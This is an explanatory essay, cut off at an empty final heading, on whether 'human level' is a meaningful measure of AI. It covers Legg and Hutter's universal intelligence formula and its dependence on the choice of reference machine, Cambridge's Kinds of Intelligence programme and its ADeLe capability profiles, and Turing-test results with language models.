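# Is "human level" a meaningful yardstick for AI?

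## The space of possible minds and measures of intelligence without humans

Human-level artificial intelligence means AI that performs as well as people. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase to describe how far AI has come and how far it has to go. The phrase is imprecise on its own, because people differ from one another and each person is good at some tasks and bad at others. It becomes a measurement only when someone specifies the people, the tasks and the conditions, such as adult volunteers solving a given set of puzzles in an hour without help. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, and most definitions require it to match humans on most or all of them. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond humans at nearly everything.

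These terms are anthropocentric because they take human abilities as the standard for all intelligence. That would be a poor standard if human minds were one unusual case among many possible minds, as the science writer Philip Ball thinks they are. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) argues that people will not understand even their own minds until they stop measuring all others against them. Whether "human level" is worth keeping depends partly on what could replace it. The boldest candidate is a definition of intelligence that does not mention humans.

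### Maps of possible minds

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman began with plain differences between adults and infants, between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between two identical computers running different programs. He wanted researchers to list what each system can and cannot do, including internal acts such as recognising a face, and work out which mechanisms make the difference, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected a space with many gaps and "not two but many extremes", with a thermostat perhaps at one of them.

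Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up the idea. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes a space that includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that anyone might build. In 2016 he mapped this space on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) redraws the map. A brick is in the bottom left corner, low on both axes. The corner for things with a high capacity for consciousness and almost no likeness to humans is empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability". He leaves it empty because, he argues, our concept of consciousness would not apply to something that behaved in very complex ways that nobody could make sense of. He would place such a thing with the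 brick and use a third axis to show its complexity.

Shanahan places chatbots at the edge of the void. They use language much as people do, but they have no body moving through a world shared with others, and in that respect he finds them stranger than a bee or an octopus. He says that the diagram would not survive close philosophical scrutiny and that he uses it for rhetoric. It is still useful because it treats likeness to humans as one property among several. Neither axis measures intelligence, so an AI system could become much more capable without moving closer to humans on the diagram.

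### One scale or many

Writers who agree that possible minds are very diverse have drawn opposite conclusions from that diversity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, pictures the space of minds as a set of nested regions. In the version on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his essays, all humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. The dot sits inside a region of "transhuman" minds, which sits inside a region of "posthuman" ones. Everything else lies outside these regions, including AIs odder than any of the minds within them. In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, he wrote that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people think of as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, would be almost the same point on a scale for minds in general. He inferred that AI might spend a long time below the human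 range and then cross all of it in what looks like a sudden jump.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the passages where he describes a scale on which a machine roughly matches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and later still vastly exceeds it.

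Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Pinker, a psychologist, objected in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to treating intelligence as a kind of power that a system can have more and more of. In his view, solving a problem takes knowledge of it, and much of that knowledge comes from trying things out in the world, which a faster computer does not speed up much.

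Yudkowsky's dot shows that human brains share a design, but this does not settle the dispute, because small differences in design can make large differences in performance on some tasks. A chess grandmaster, for example, beats a beginner practically every time. The dot also does not provide a single scale on which to place all other minds.

The narrow-band claim does imply, however, that AI should cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts, a research project on the course of AI development, examined this in case studies of individual tasks from 2020. Chess programs took about half a century to get from a beginner's level to superhuman play, and Go programs took more than thirty years. Programs that classify a standard set of photographs took only about three years to get from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

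These cases are evidence against the claim that the human range is generally narrow, though weaker evidence than the chess figure suggests. The time AI takes to cross the range depends on research effort and the price of computing as well as on the range's width. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also had in mind a general intelligence that improves at everything together, whereas each of these programs did one thing. Still, the width of the human range evidently varies by task, so anyone who predicts that AI will soon cross it needs to specify the task.

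### A formula for any agent

A single scale for all minds needs a definition of what it measures. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt at one in *Universal Intelligence*. They gathered experts' informal definitions of intelligence, condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. They rejected a measure like IQ, which ranks a person relative to other people, because machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes every year.

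In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Rewards replace instructions because nobody can explain a task to an arbitrary system, a problem researchers also face when they test animals. The total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and some rule must set their weights.

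They take the weights from simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it; a long random string has a high one. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

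Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. They illustrate it with a question from an ordinary intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? People answer 10, which is the correct answer on the test, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that prefers the simplest explanation does well, on average, across environments weighted by simplicity.

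Some of the results match intuition. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. The formula applies equally to a bat, a person or a program. Its main practical drawback, as Legg and Hutter say, is that no procedure can compute K exactly, so it can only be approximated.

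### The choice of reference machine

The words "some fixed universal computer" raise a deeper difficulty. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing elsewhere, while agent B fails in the first and gets the full reward in the other two. The table gives their scores on two reference machines, with each environment's weight in brackets.

| | K of environment 1 | K of environment 2 | K of environment 3 | Score of A | Score of B |
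|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.125) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Second machine | 3 (0.125) | 1 (0.5) | 2 (0.25) | 0.125 | 0.75 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither has changed in any way.

Legg and Hutter point out that K hardly depends on the machine. One universal computer can simulate another, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the simulating program. No K in the table changes by more than two bits. But an environment's weight is 2^−K, so a change of two bits multiplies or divides the weight by four, and a change of ten bits by about a thousand. These changes matter more because simple environments determine most of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below.

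The choice of reference machine can determine almost all of an agent's score. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) restates his 2009 proof that, for any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's universal intelligence is arbitrarily close to its reward in that environment. If the environment is a game of noughts and crosses, the score measures almost nothing but skill at that game.

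*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) took this further, with Hutter criticising his own measure. The paper examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to collect the most reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the highest possible score when judged by its own reference machine. But for any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the same button, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that puts about half of the weight on one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, and gives no reward after the first departure from it. An AIXI that plans with these weights will also keep pressing the button, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. That AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when judged by a different machine,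 while an agent that always presses the button scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when judged by the rigged one. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

That proof shows that bad machines exist, but nobody would choose one by accident. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives some reason to think that ordinary choices behave better. It describes a practical test that samples random programs from a very simple universal machine and runs agents in the resulting environments. Agents that ought to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine had little effect on the results. But the paper tried only one basic design, and small changes to it are a mild test. The defence also lacks a rule for telling a natural machine from a contrived one. Legg and Hutter suggested taking the machine with the fewest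 internal states, and eight years later Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight. A human therefore still has to decide which tasks count as simple, even though the formula removes humans from the list of tasks.

### The same test for people and a program

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had been working towards a usable test of this kind since the 1990s. His earlier "C-test" asked people for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, with the difficulty of each series measured by a computable variant of K. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple programs could do reasonably well on ordinary IQ tests, which suggested that letter series did not capture all of intelligence either.

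Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive test for any subject, whether human, animal, machine or extraterrestrial, at any speed and any level of ability. It is an "anytime" test, meaning the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts its difficulty to the subject. It gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do, and it uses only environments that respond quickly to the subject's actions and separate good subjects from bad ones. In a simple example, a chimpanzee has three buttons, and a ball appears in one of three cells. The chimpanzee earns a banana by pressing the button that matches the ball's cell.

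In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others tried a simplified version on twenty people and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The subject moved around a set of connected cells with two other figures, one that left rewards behind it and one that left penalties. The seven environments grew from three cells to nine. People saw them as symbols on a screen, with no explanation of what they meant. The average scores of the people and the algorithm did not differ significantly.

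Nobody took this to mean that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The trial was small and the environments were simple, so a better version might have separated the two. I suspect

 that the larger cause was the absence of anything people know about. Experience with objects, language and other people's motives is worth little among arbitrary symbols, and a test that gives no credit for it will miss most of what separates a person from a table of estimates.

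### Human priors and human specialisation

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a useful measure has to build in such knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its priors (what it starts out with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A fair comparison therefore needs subjects with similar priors. Chollet chose the priors that psychologists ascribe to human infants, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and designed a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require no other knowledge. He also chose human tasks, since he saw no practical use in an average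 over all possible tasks. His measure is deliberately anthropocentric, and he conceded that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks even this concedes too much. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot see our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at it compared with modern chess programs.

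Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly answered LeCun in December 2025. He said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without such limits. A yardstick for actual systems has to take the limits into account.

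Their replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence," still relies partly on the human standard. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It is measured by how fast it learns. They reject Chollet's advice to benchmark against people, yet half of their definition compares the system with people, and they leave open what makes a task useful. Their objection to Legg and Hutter's formula also fails. They are right that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment, but the formula doesn't require this, because it gives every agent a score without setting a pass mark.

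### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the single scale. They call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop treating a feat such as chess as a mark of intelligence once a machine manages it. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Someone could list all the types of task, weight them and compute that a system has intelligence 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different number. It is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. They note that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes are not the standard.

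They prefer the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. The more an intelligence resembles ours in its behaviour or inner workings, the more familiar it is, and AI is the strangest that people have met so far. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, but this does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people lack it. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test shows little about an AI system's other abilities, because the link between such puzzles and wider competence has been observed only in humans.

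The complaint about shifting is the weakest of the three. Programs turned out to be able to play chess well with little more than fast search, and it is ordinary good practice to drop a test that doesn't measure what it was meant to. The strength of the complaint about principle depends on what the human-level yardstick is used for. Ben Goertzel, whose work on AGI they cite, agrees that general intelligence is not necessarily tied to humans, and explains that researchers aim at the human level because it gives them a concrete target. That reason is practical and doesn't assume that all minds should be measured against humans.

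The serious objection to "human level" is that it is vague, and the trouble with reference machines supports this. Even the most careful attempt to leave humans out relied on weights that somebody had to choose. But different weights can still produce the same ranking. In the example with three environments, the ranking flipped because each agent succeeded where the other failed. An agent that succeeded in all three would have come first on either machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede something similar when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". "Above" and "below" are meaningful without an exact scale when one system is better at nearly everything. But if a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder, any single verdict depends mostly on how the tasks are weighted.

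## The Kinds of Intelligence programme in Cambridge

The Kinds of Intelligence programme has tried to build tools for scoring different abilities separately, so that researchers who distrust single verdicts can leave the weighting to whoever needs it. The programme is part of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, where philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study machines, people and other animals together. Its ultimate aim, according to the centre's *Kinds of intelligence* page, is "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid.

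An early staff list from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science names Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, as the programme's director. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist who has tested memory in animals and children, held the post in 2022. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of cognitive science, was the next director, from April 2023 to June 2026 according to his CV (Shevlin, 2026). He has worked as a philosopher at Google DeepMind since May 2026 and remains an associate director of the Centre. John Burden, a computer scientist, led the programme with him, and the profile *John Burden*, from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), lists him as co-director.

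### A psychometrics for every kind of mind

Much of the programme's theory comes from José Hernández-Orallo, who co-invented the anytime test. In the preface to his book *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) observes that the people who developed tests for humans and animals prominently used humans as the yardstick. He proposes instead a "universal psychometrics", which would extend the science of measuring mental abilities and traits to everything in what he calls the "machine kingdom". By this he means any system that interacts with its surroundings, such as a person, a crow, a chatbot, a swarm of robots, or a person working with a machine.

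His argument starts from the fact that existing tests do not carry over from one kind of subject to another. Machines can game tests that work well on people, as simple programs did with IQ tests. He wants to keep the older tools but rebuild them on computational foundations, so that living things become particular cases of a more general theory. But those foundations have the same problem with reference machines, and the programme's later work has relied more on catalogues of tasks and abilities than on a formula for intelligence.

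In 2018, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues proposed the first such catalogue, an "atlas of intelligence", in *Mapping Intelligence*. They compared two existing charts. Shanahan's chart of human-likeness and consciousness covers a huge range of systems but contains no measurements. The other plots test results on social and physical problems, but only for children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The atlas was meant to combine the breadth of the first with the data of the second. It would list systems, tests and results, and let users choose which dimensions to plot.

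Bhatnagar and colleagues list "Beyond Anthropocentrism" among their ten motives, arguing that people still find it hard to recognise and compare intelligence in other species or in AI without using humans as a yardstick. They also object to loose animal comparisons, such as the claim that AI has reached the level of a rat. They would rather compare the rat's profile with that of a particular AI system. Humans stay on these maps, but their position depends on the dimensions the user selects.

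### Animals as evidence of general intelligence

The programme still used a human standard in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), where Shevlin, Vold and two colleagues defined AGI as AI "capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve". But they described general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks, and they found it in animals such as bees that learn from one another, birds that navigate across continents, and crows and their relatives, which use tools and have remarkable memories. They thought the AI of the time fell far short of many animals.

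A machine with exactly a crow's abilities would have general intelligence in their sense, but it would not be AGI by their definition, which requires doing almost all the tasks that humans can. A definition of AGI that relies on human tasks therefore combines two separate properties, generality and reaching the human level.

It is also hard to compare the minds of different animal species fairly. Shevlin and colleagues point out that an animal has to see reasonably well to take the usual mirror test of self-recognition, and that a fish cannot handle a tool as an octopus can. An animal may also fail a test of reasoning because it cannot hold back an impulse. Psychologists have nevertheless found some tasks that work across species, since many animals see, move about and want food.

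In 2019, members of the programme launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that used those tasks. Each entrant's program controlled an agent in a simulated arena with realistic physics. To reach a reward, the agent had to get round obstacles, avoid penalties or keep track of things that had gone out of sight. Entrants could train their agents in a general playground but did not see the tests in advance, so the agents, like animals in an experiment, had not practised them.

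In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues published the first direct comparison with people. They gave tests from the arena to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared the results with those of 30 AI agents, including the competition's two best. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did significantly better when they had to take a detour, find a reward by ruling out the other places it could be, or remember an object they could no longer see. Both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024 another team from the programme let language models that could process images control the agent. The models completed some tests without extra training, but children still outperformed them.

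Those scores are long out of date, as are both generations of AI, but the design is still instructive. A total would have shown only that children won, whereas the separate scores show where they won and where nobody did. Cheke, who worked on both comparisons, emphasises "pattern, rather than sum, of performance" in her research, according to the OECD's *Lucy Cheke* page.

### From task demands to a capability profile

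The programme's most developed method is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues at Cambridge, Valencia, Princeton, Microsoft and elsewhere published it in *Nature* in April 2026, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their preprint of the same name (2025) had described the method and most of the results a year earlier.

ADeLe begins by rating tasks against 18 rubrics, each of which describes one kind of demand and sets out levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven of the rubrics are for abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for branches of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume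 reflects how long a competent person would take to answer it. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to predict where Sally will look. This task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would cost too much, so Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those levels.

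The researchers then run an AI system on the questions to work out its profile. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot how often the system succeeds at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike accuracy, this score is meant not to depend on which questions the examiner chose. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected questions on natural science correctly, which gave it an ability of 4.3 for that kind of knowledge. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

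The score also does not depend on which other systems took the test, as it would in the IQ-style rankings that Legg and Hutter rejected. The ADeLe Team gives an example of the problem with such dependence. Researchers have looked for the basic abilities of language models with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds abilities through the differences between subjects. One group found three abilities and another only one. The method misses any ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has, because such an ability explains no differences between them. Rubrics that researchers fix in advance avoid this problem.

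The last step is to predict whether a system will succeed at a new task. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and the task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. In practice, Zhou and colleagues made their forecasts with a separate statistical model for each AI system. Each model was trained on that system's past successes and failures to predict the result from the demand levels and the chance of guessing the answer.

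They scored the forecasts by how often a question that the system got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The average across 15 language models was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for whole benchmarks that the forecaster had not seen. A language model trained to forecast from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* summary reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's ranking score of 0.88, which the preprint gives for familiar tasks and which is not a percentage of correct forecasts.

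The method also exposed problems with the benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. The best overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. These problems help explain why researchers disagreed about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more.

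The AI systems' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while models that work through a problem in steps before answering had gained most in reasoning. These models also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. A single overall score would have hidden these differences. The ADeLe Team criticises the time horizon for a similar reason: it rates AI by the length of the tasks it can do, which resembles using the volume scale alone.

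The first version of ADeLe covers only text and has few questions at level 5 or above, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it profiles. It also still relies partly on humans. Zhou and colleagues drew the abilities from research on people, animals and AI, and left out human categories such as working memory that explain little about machines. But they define the volume scale by the time competent people take, and they accept in the *Nature* supplement that all such lists are "culture-laden", partly because they want humans to be able to understand them. The choice of abilities may matter less than it seems to, since a poor choice should show up as poor forecasts, a check that universal intelligence lacked for its choice of reference machine.

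### Scales tied to the world population

ADeLe's levels have one more weakness. Nothing guarantees that level 4 in reasoning is as hard to reach as level 4 in knowledge, so a profile may seem lopsided only because its scales have different units. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this by tying every scale to the same reference, the population of the world. Hernández-Orallo is again among the authors. The level L of a task depends on p, the share of all living people who would succeed at it:

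L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, so each step up divides the share of people who succeed by B. With a base of 10, a task that 1 person in 10 can do is at level 1, and a task that 1 in 100 can do is at level 2. An AI system with an ability of 2 would then succeed about half the time at level 2 tasks.

The original scales all assumed a base of about 10. When Romero and colleagues checked the rubrics' levels against estimates of how many people would succeed, they found very different bases. Knowledge had a base of about 5.1, so a task that 1 person in 100 can do is at level 2.8. Volume had a base of about 32, so a task that equally few people can do is at level 1.3. They report that, after this adjustment, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other respects.

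Some of the bases are implausible. Spatial reasoning came out at 1.26, which would put the 1-in-100 task at level 20, far above anything in the rubric. The formula uses the slope of the fitted line but not its starting point, and the few spatial questions were already hard at the lowest levels. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, which would mean that people found harder questions easier. This is probably because there were too few questions. The researchers conclude that some scales need new levels and harder questions.

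A larger difficulty is that nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. The data come from school tests, online reasoning tests and a British health study, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust for the difference between the people tested and the world population. One question asked for a man's walking speed, given the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it in the international PISA test answered correctly. The model had to estimate the rate for everyone alive, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

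The researchers could check the method only on a smaller version of the problem. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The table compares these estimates with the simplest alternative, which is to use the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| Test | Correlation with the true rates: language models | Correlation: unadjusted subgroup rates | Average error: language models | Average error: unadjusted |
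|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (online reasoning tests) | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 to 4 points | 7 points |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |

On ICAR the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS they made the ranking of questions by difficulty worse than no adjustment would have, and only two of the five models reduced the error, both slightly. Their estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but at only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. But the scale is supposed to represent the world, and most people live outside the countries where the method works. The bases are best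 read as a demonstration of the idea until better human data exist.

Romero and colleagues reject the usual "human level", which often means the average score of whichever students or online workers were easy to recruit. They blame the belief in a standard human ability for "blurry concepts" such as AGI and superintelligence. But they still use people to set the units of their scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale without being temperatures to aim for. Groups of people can then be placed on the same scales as AI systems, each with its own profile. The choice of group still matters when interpreting the results. The world population includes babies and people with dementia, and the researchers acknowledge that AI may match it more easily than it would match healthy, educated adults.

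### Cultural technologies or minds

All this work assumes that it makes sense to measure AI systems and people on the same scales. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley and an external adviser to the programme, doubts that large models can be sensibly compared with people in this way. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, she and her co-authors Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, rather than think of them as intelligent agents. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask whether a language model has reached human level than to ask the same of a library.

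Gopnik's research with children supports a distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering something new. In one task from her group, people had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but the teapot is the useful choice because people can trace round its base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, but the language models of 2023 did so less reliably.

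One reply is that the origin of a system's abilities does not determine what they are. People also learn most of what they know from others. Unlike a library, a language model has a success rate on problems that its source texts do not discuss, and ADeLe can forecast that rate with some accuracy. The atypicality scale is relevant here because it separates questions that a model may have seen in training from those it probably has not. If models only passed on what people had written, it would be surprising that working through a problem in steps improves their reasoning much more than their knowledge.

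Gopnik and her co-authors could accept all of this and still deny that the models are minds, because a technology can have measurable abilities too. Their view is more persuasive as a criticism of what ADeLe leaves out. ADeLe uses ready-made questions with known answers, whereas a child in a new place decides what to investigate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had few tests in which systems interact with their surroundings and adapt their decisions, the kind of behaviour the Animal-AI arena was built to observe.

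## Definitions of AGI by comparison with human minds

### The Turing test

The oldest proposal for comparing machines with people is an interactive test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the hidden players are a person and a machine, and both try to seem human.

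Turing saw a strong objection to his game, which was that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it is very different from what people do. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing replied that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine could win anyway. A win therefore counts in a machine's favour, even though a loss shows little. A machine may also have to hide its strengths to win. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

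French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, developed the objection with a story about an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail. French accepted that a machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he thought that nothing could pass without having experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a teddy bear, and compare the answers with those of people polled the day before. The answers depend on a lifetime of half-conscious associations. French argued that even a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees would give itself away. He concluded that the test detects "culturally-oriented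 human intelligence" and is of little use for intelligence in general.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes and then picked the human. The researchers told some of the systems to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, mostly replied in fewer than five words and knew little about the world. The table gives the results of 1,023 games.

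| System | Told to play the 19-year-old? | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges who could not tell the machine from the person would have picked each as the human half the time. These judges picked GPT-4.5, playing a teenager, significantly more often than they picked the real person.

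The result went against French's forecast, since GPT-4.5 had never fallen off a bicycle or tasted a strawberry. But the judges rarely asked questions as searching as his. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A player's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human. Five minutes with casual judges is also a fairly weak test. ELIZA passed for human in 27% of its games with the online workers, close to the 30% that Turing had predicted for machines in the year 2000.

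French's main point still holds. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often when it played a teenager with little knowledge, but this doesn't mean it became twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of humanlikeness.

### How "AGI" came to mean parity with people

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), the term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, published in 2007. The book's definition, which did not mention people, required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability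 to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that researchers took up the term AGI because they were frustrated with programs such as Deep Blue that could do only one thing. Early ambitions for AI included physical work such as greasing a car. When robots kept struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

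Definitions of AGI that require it to match humans differ on which humans it must match. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several of these definitions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence. Another definition requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could meet Marcus's definition years before it met the other.

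### Percentiles of human performance

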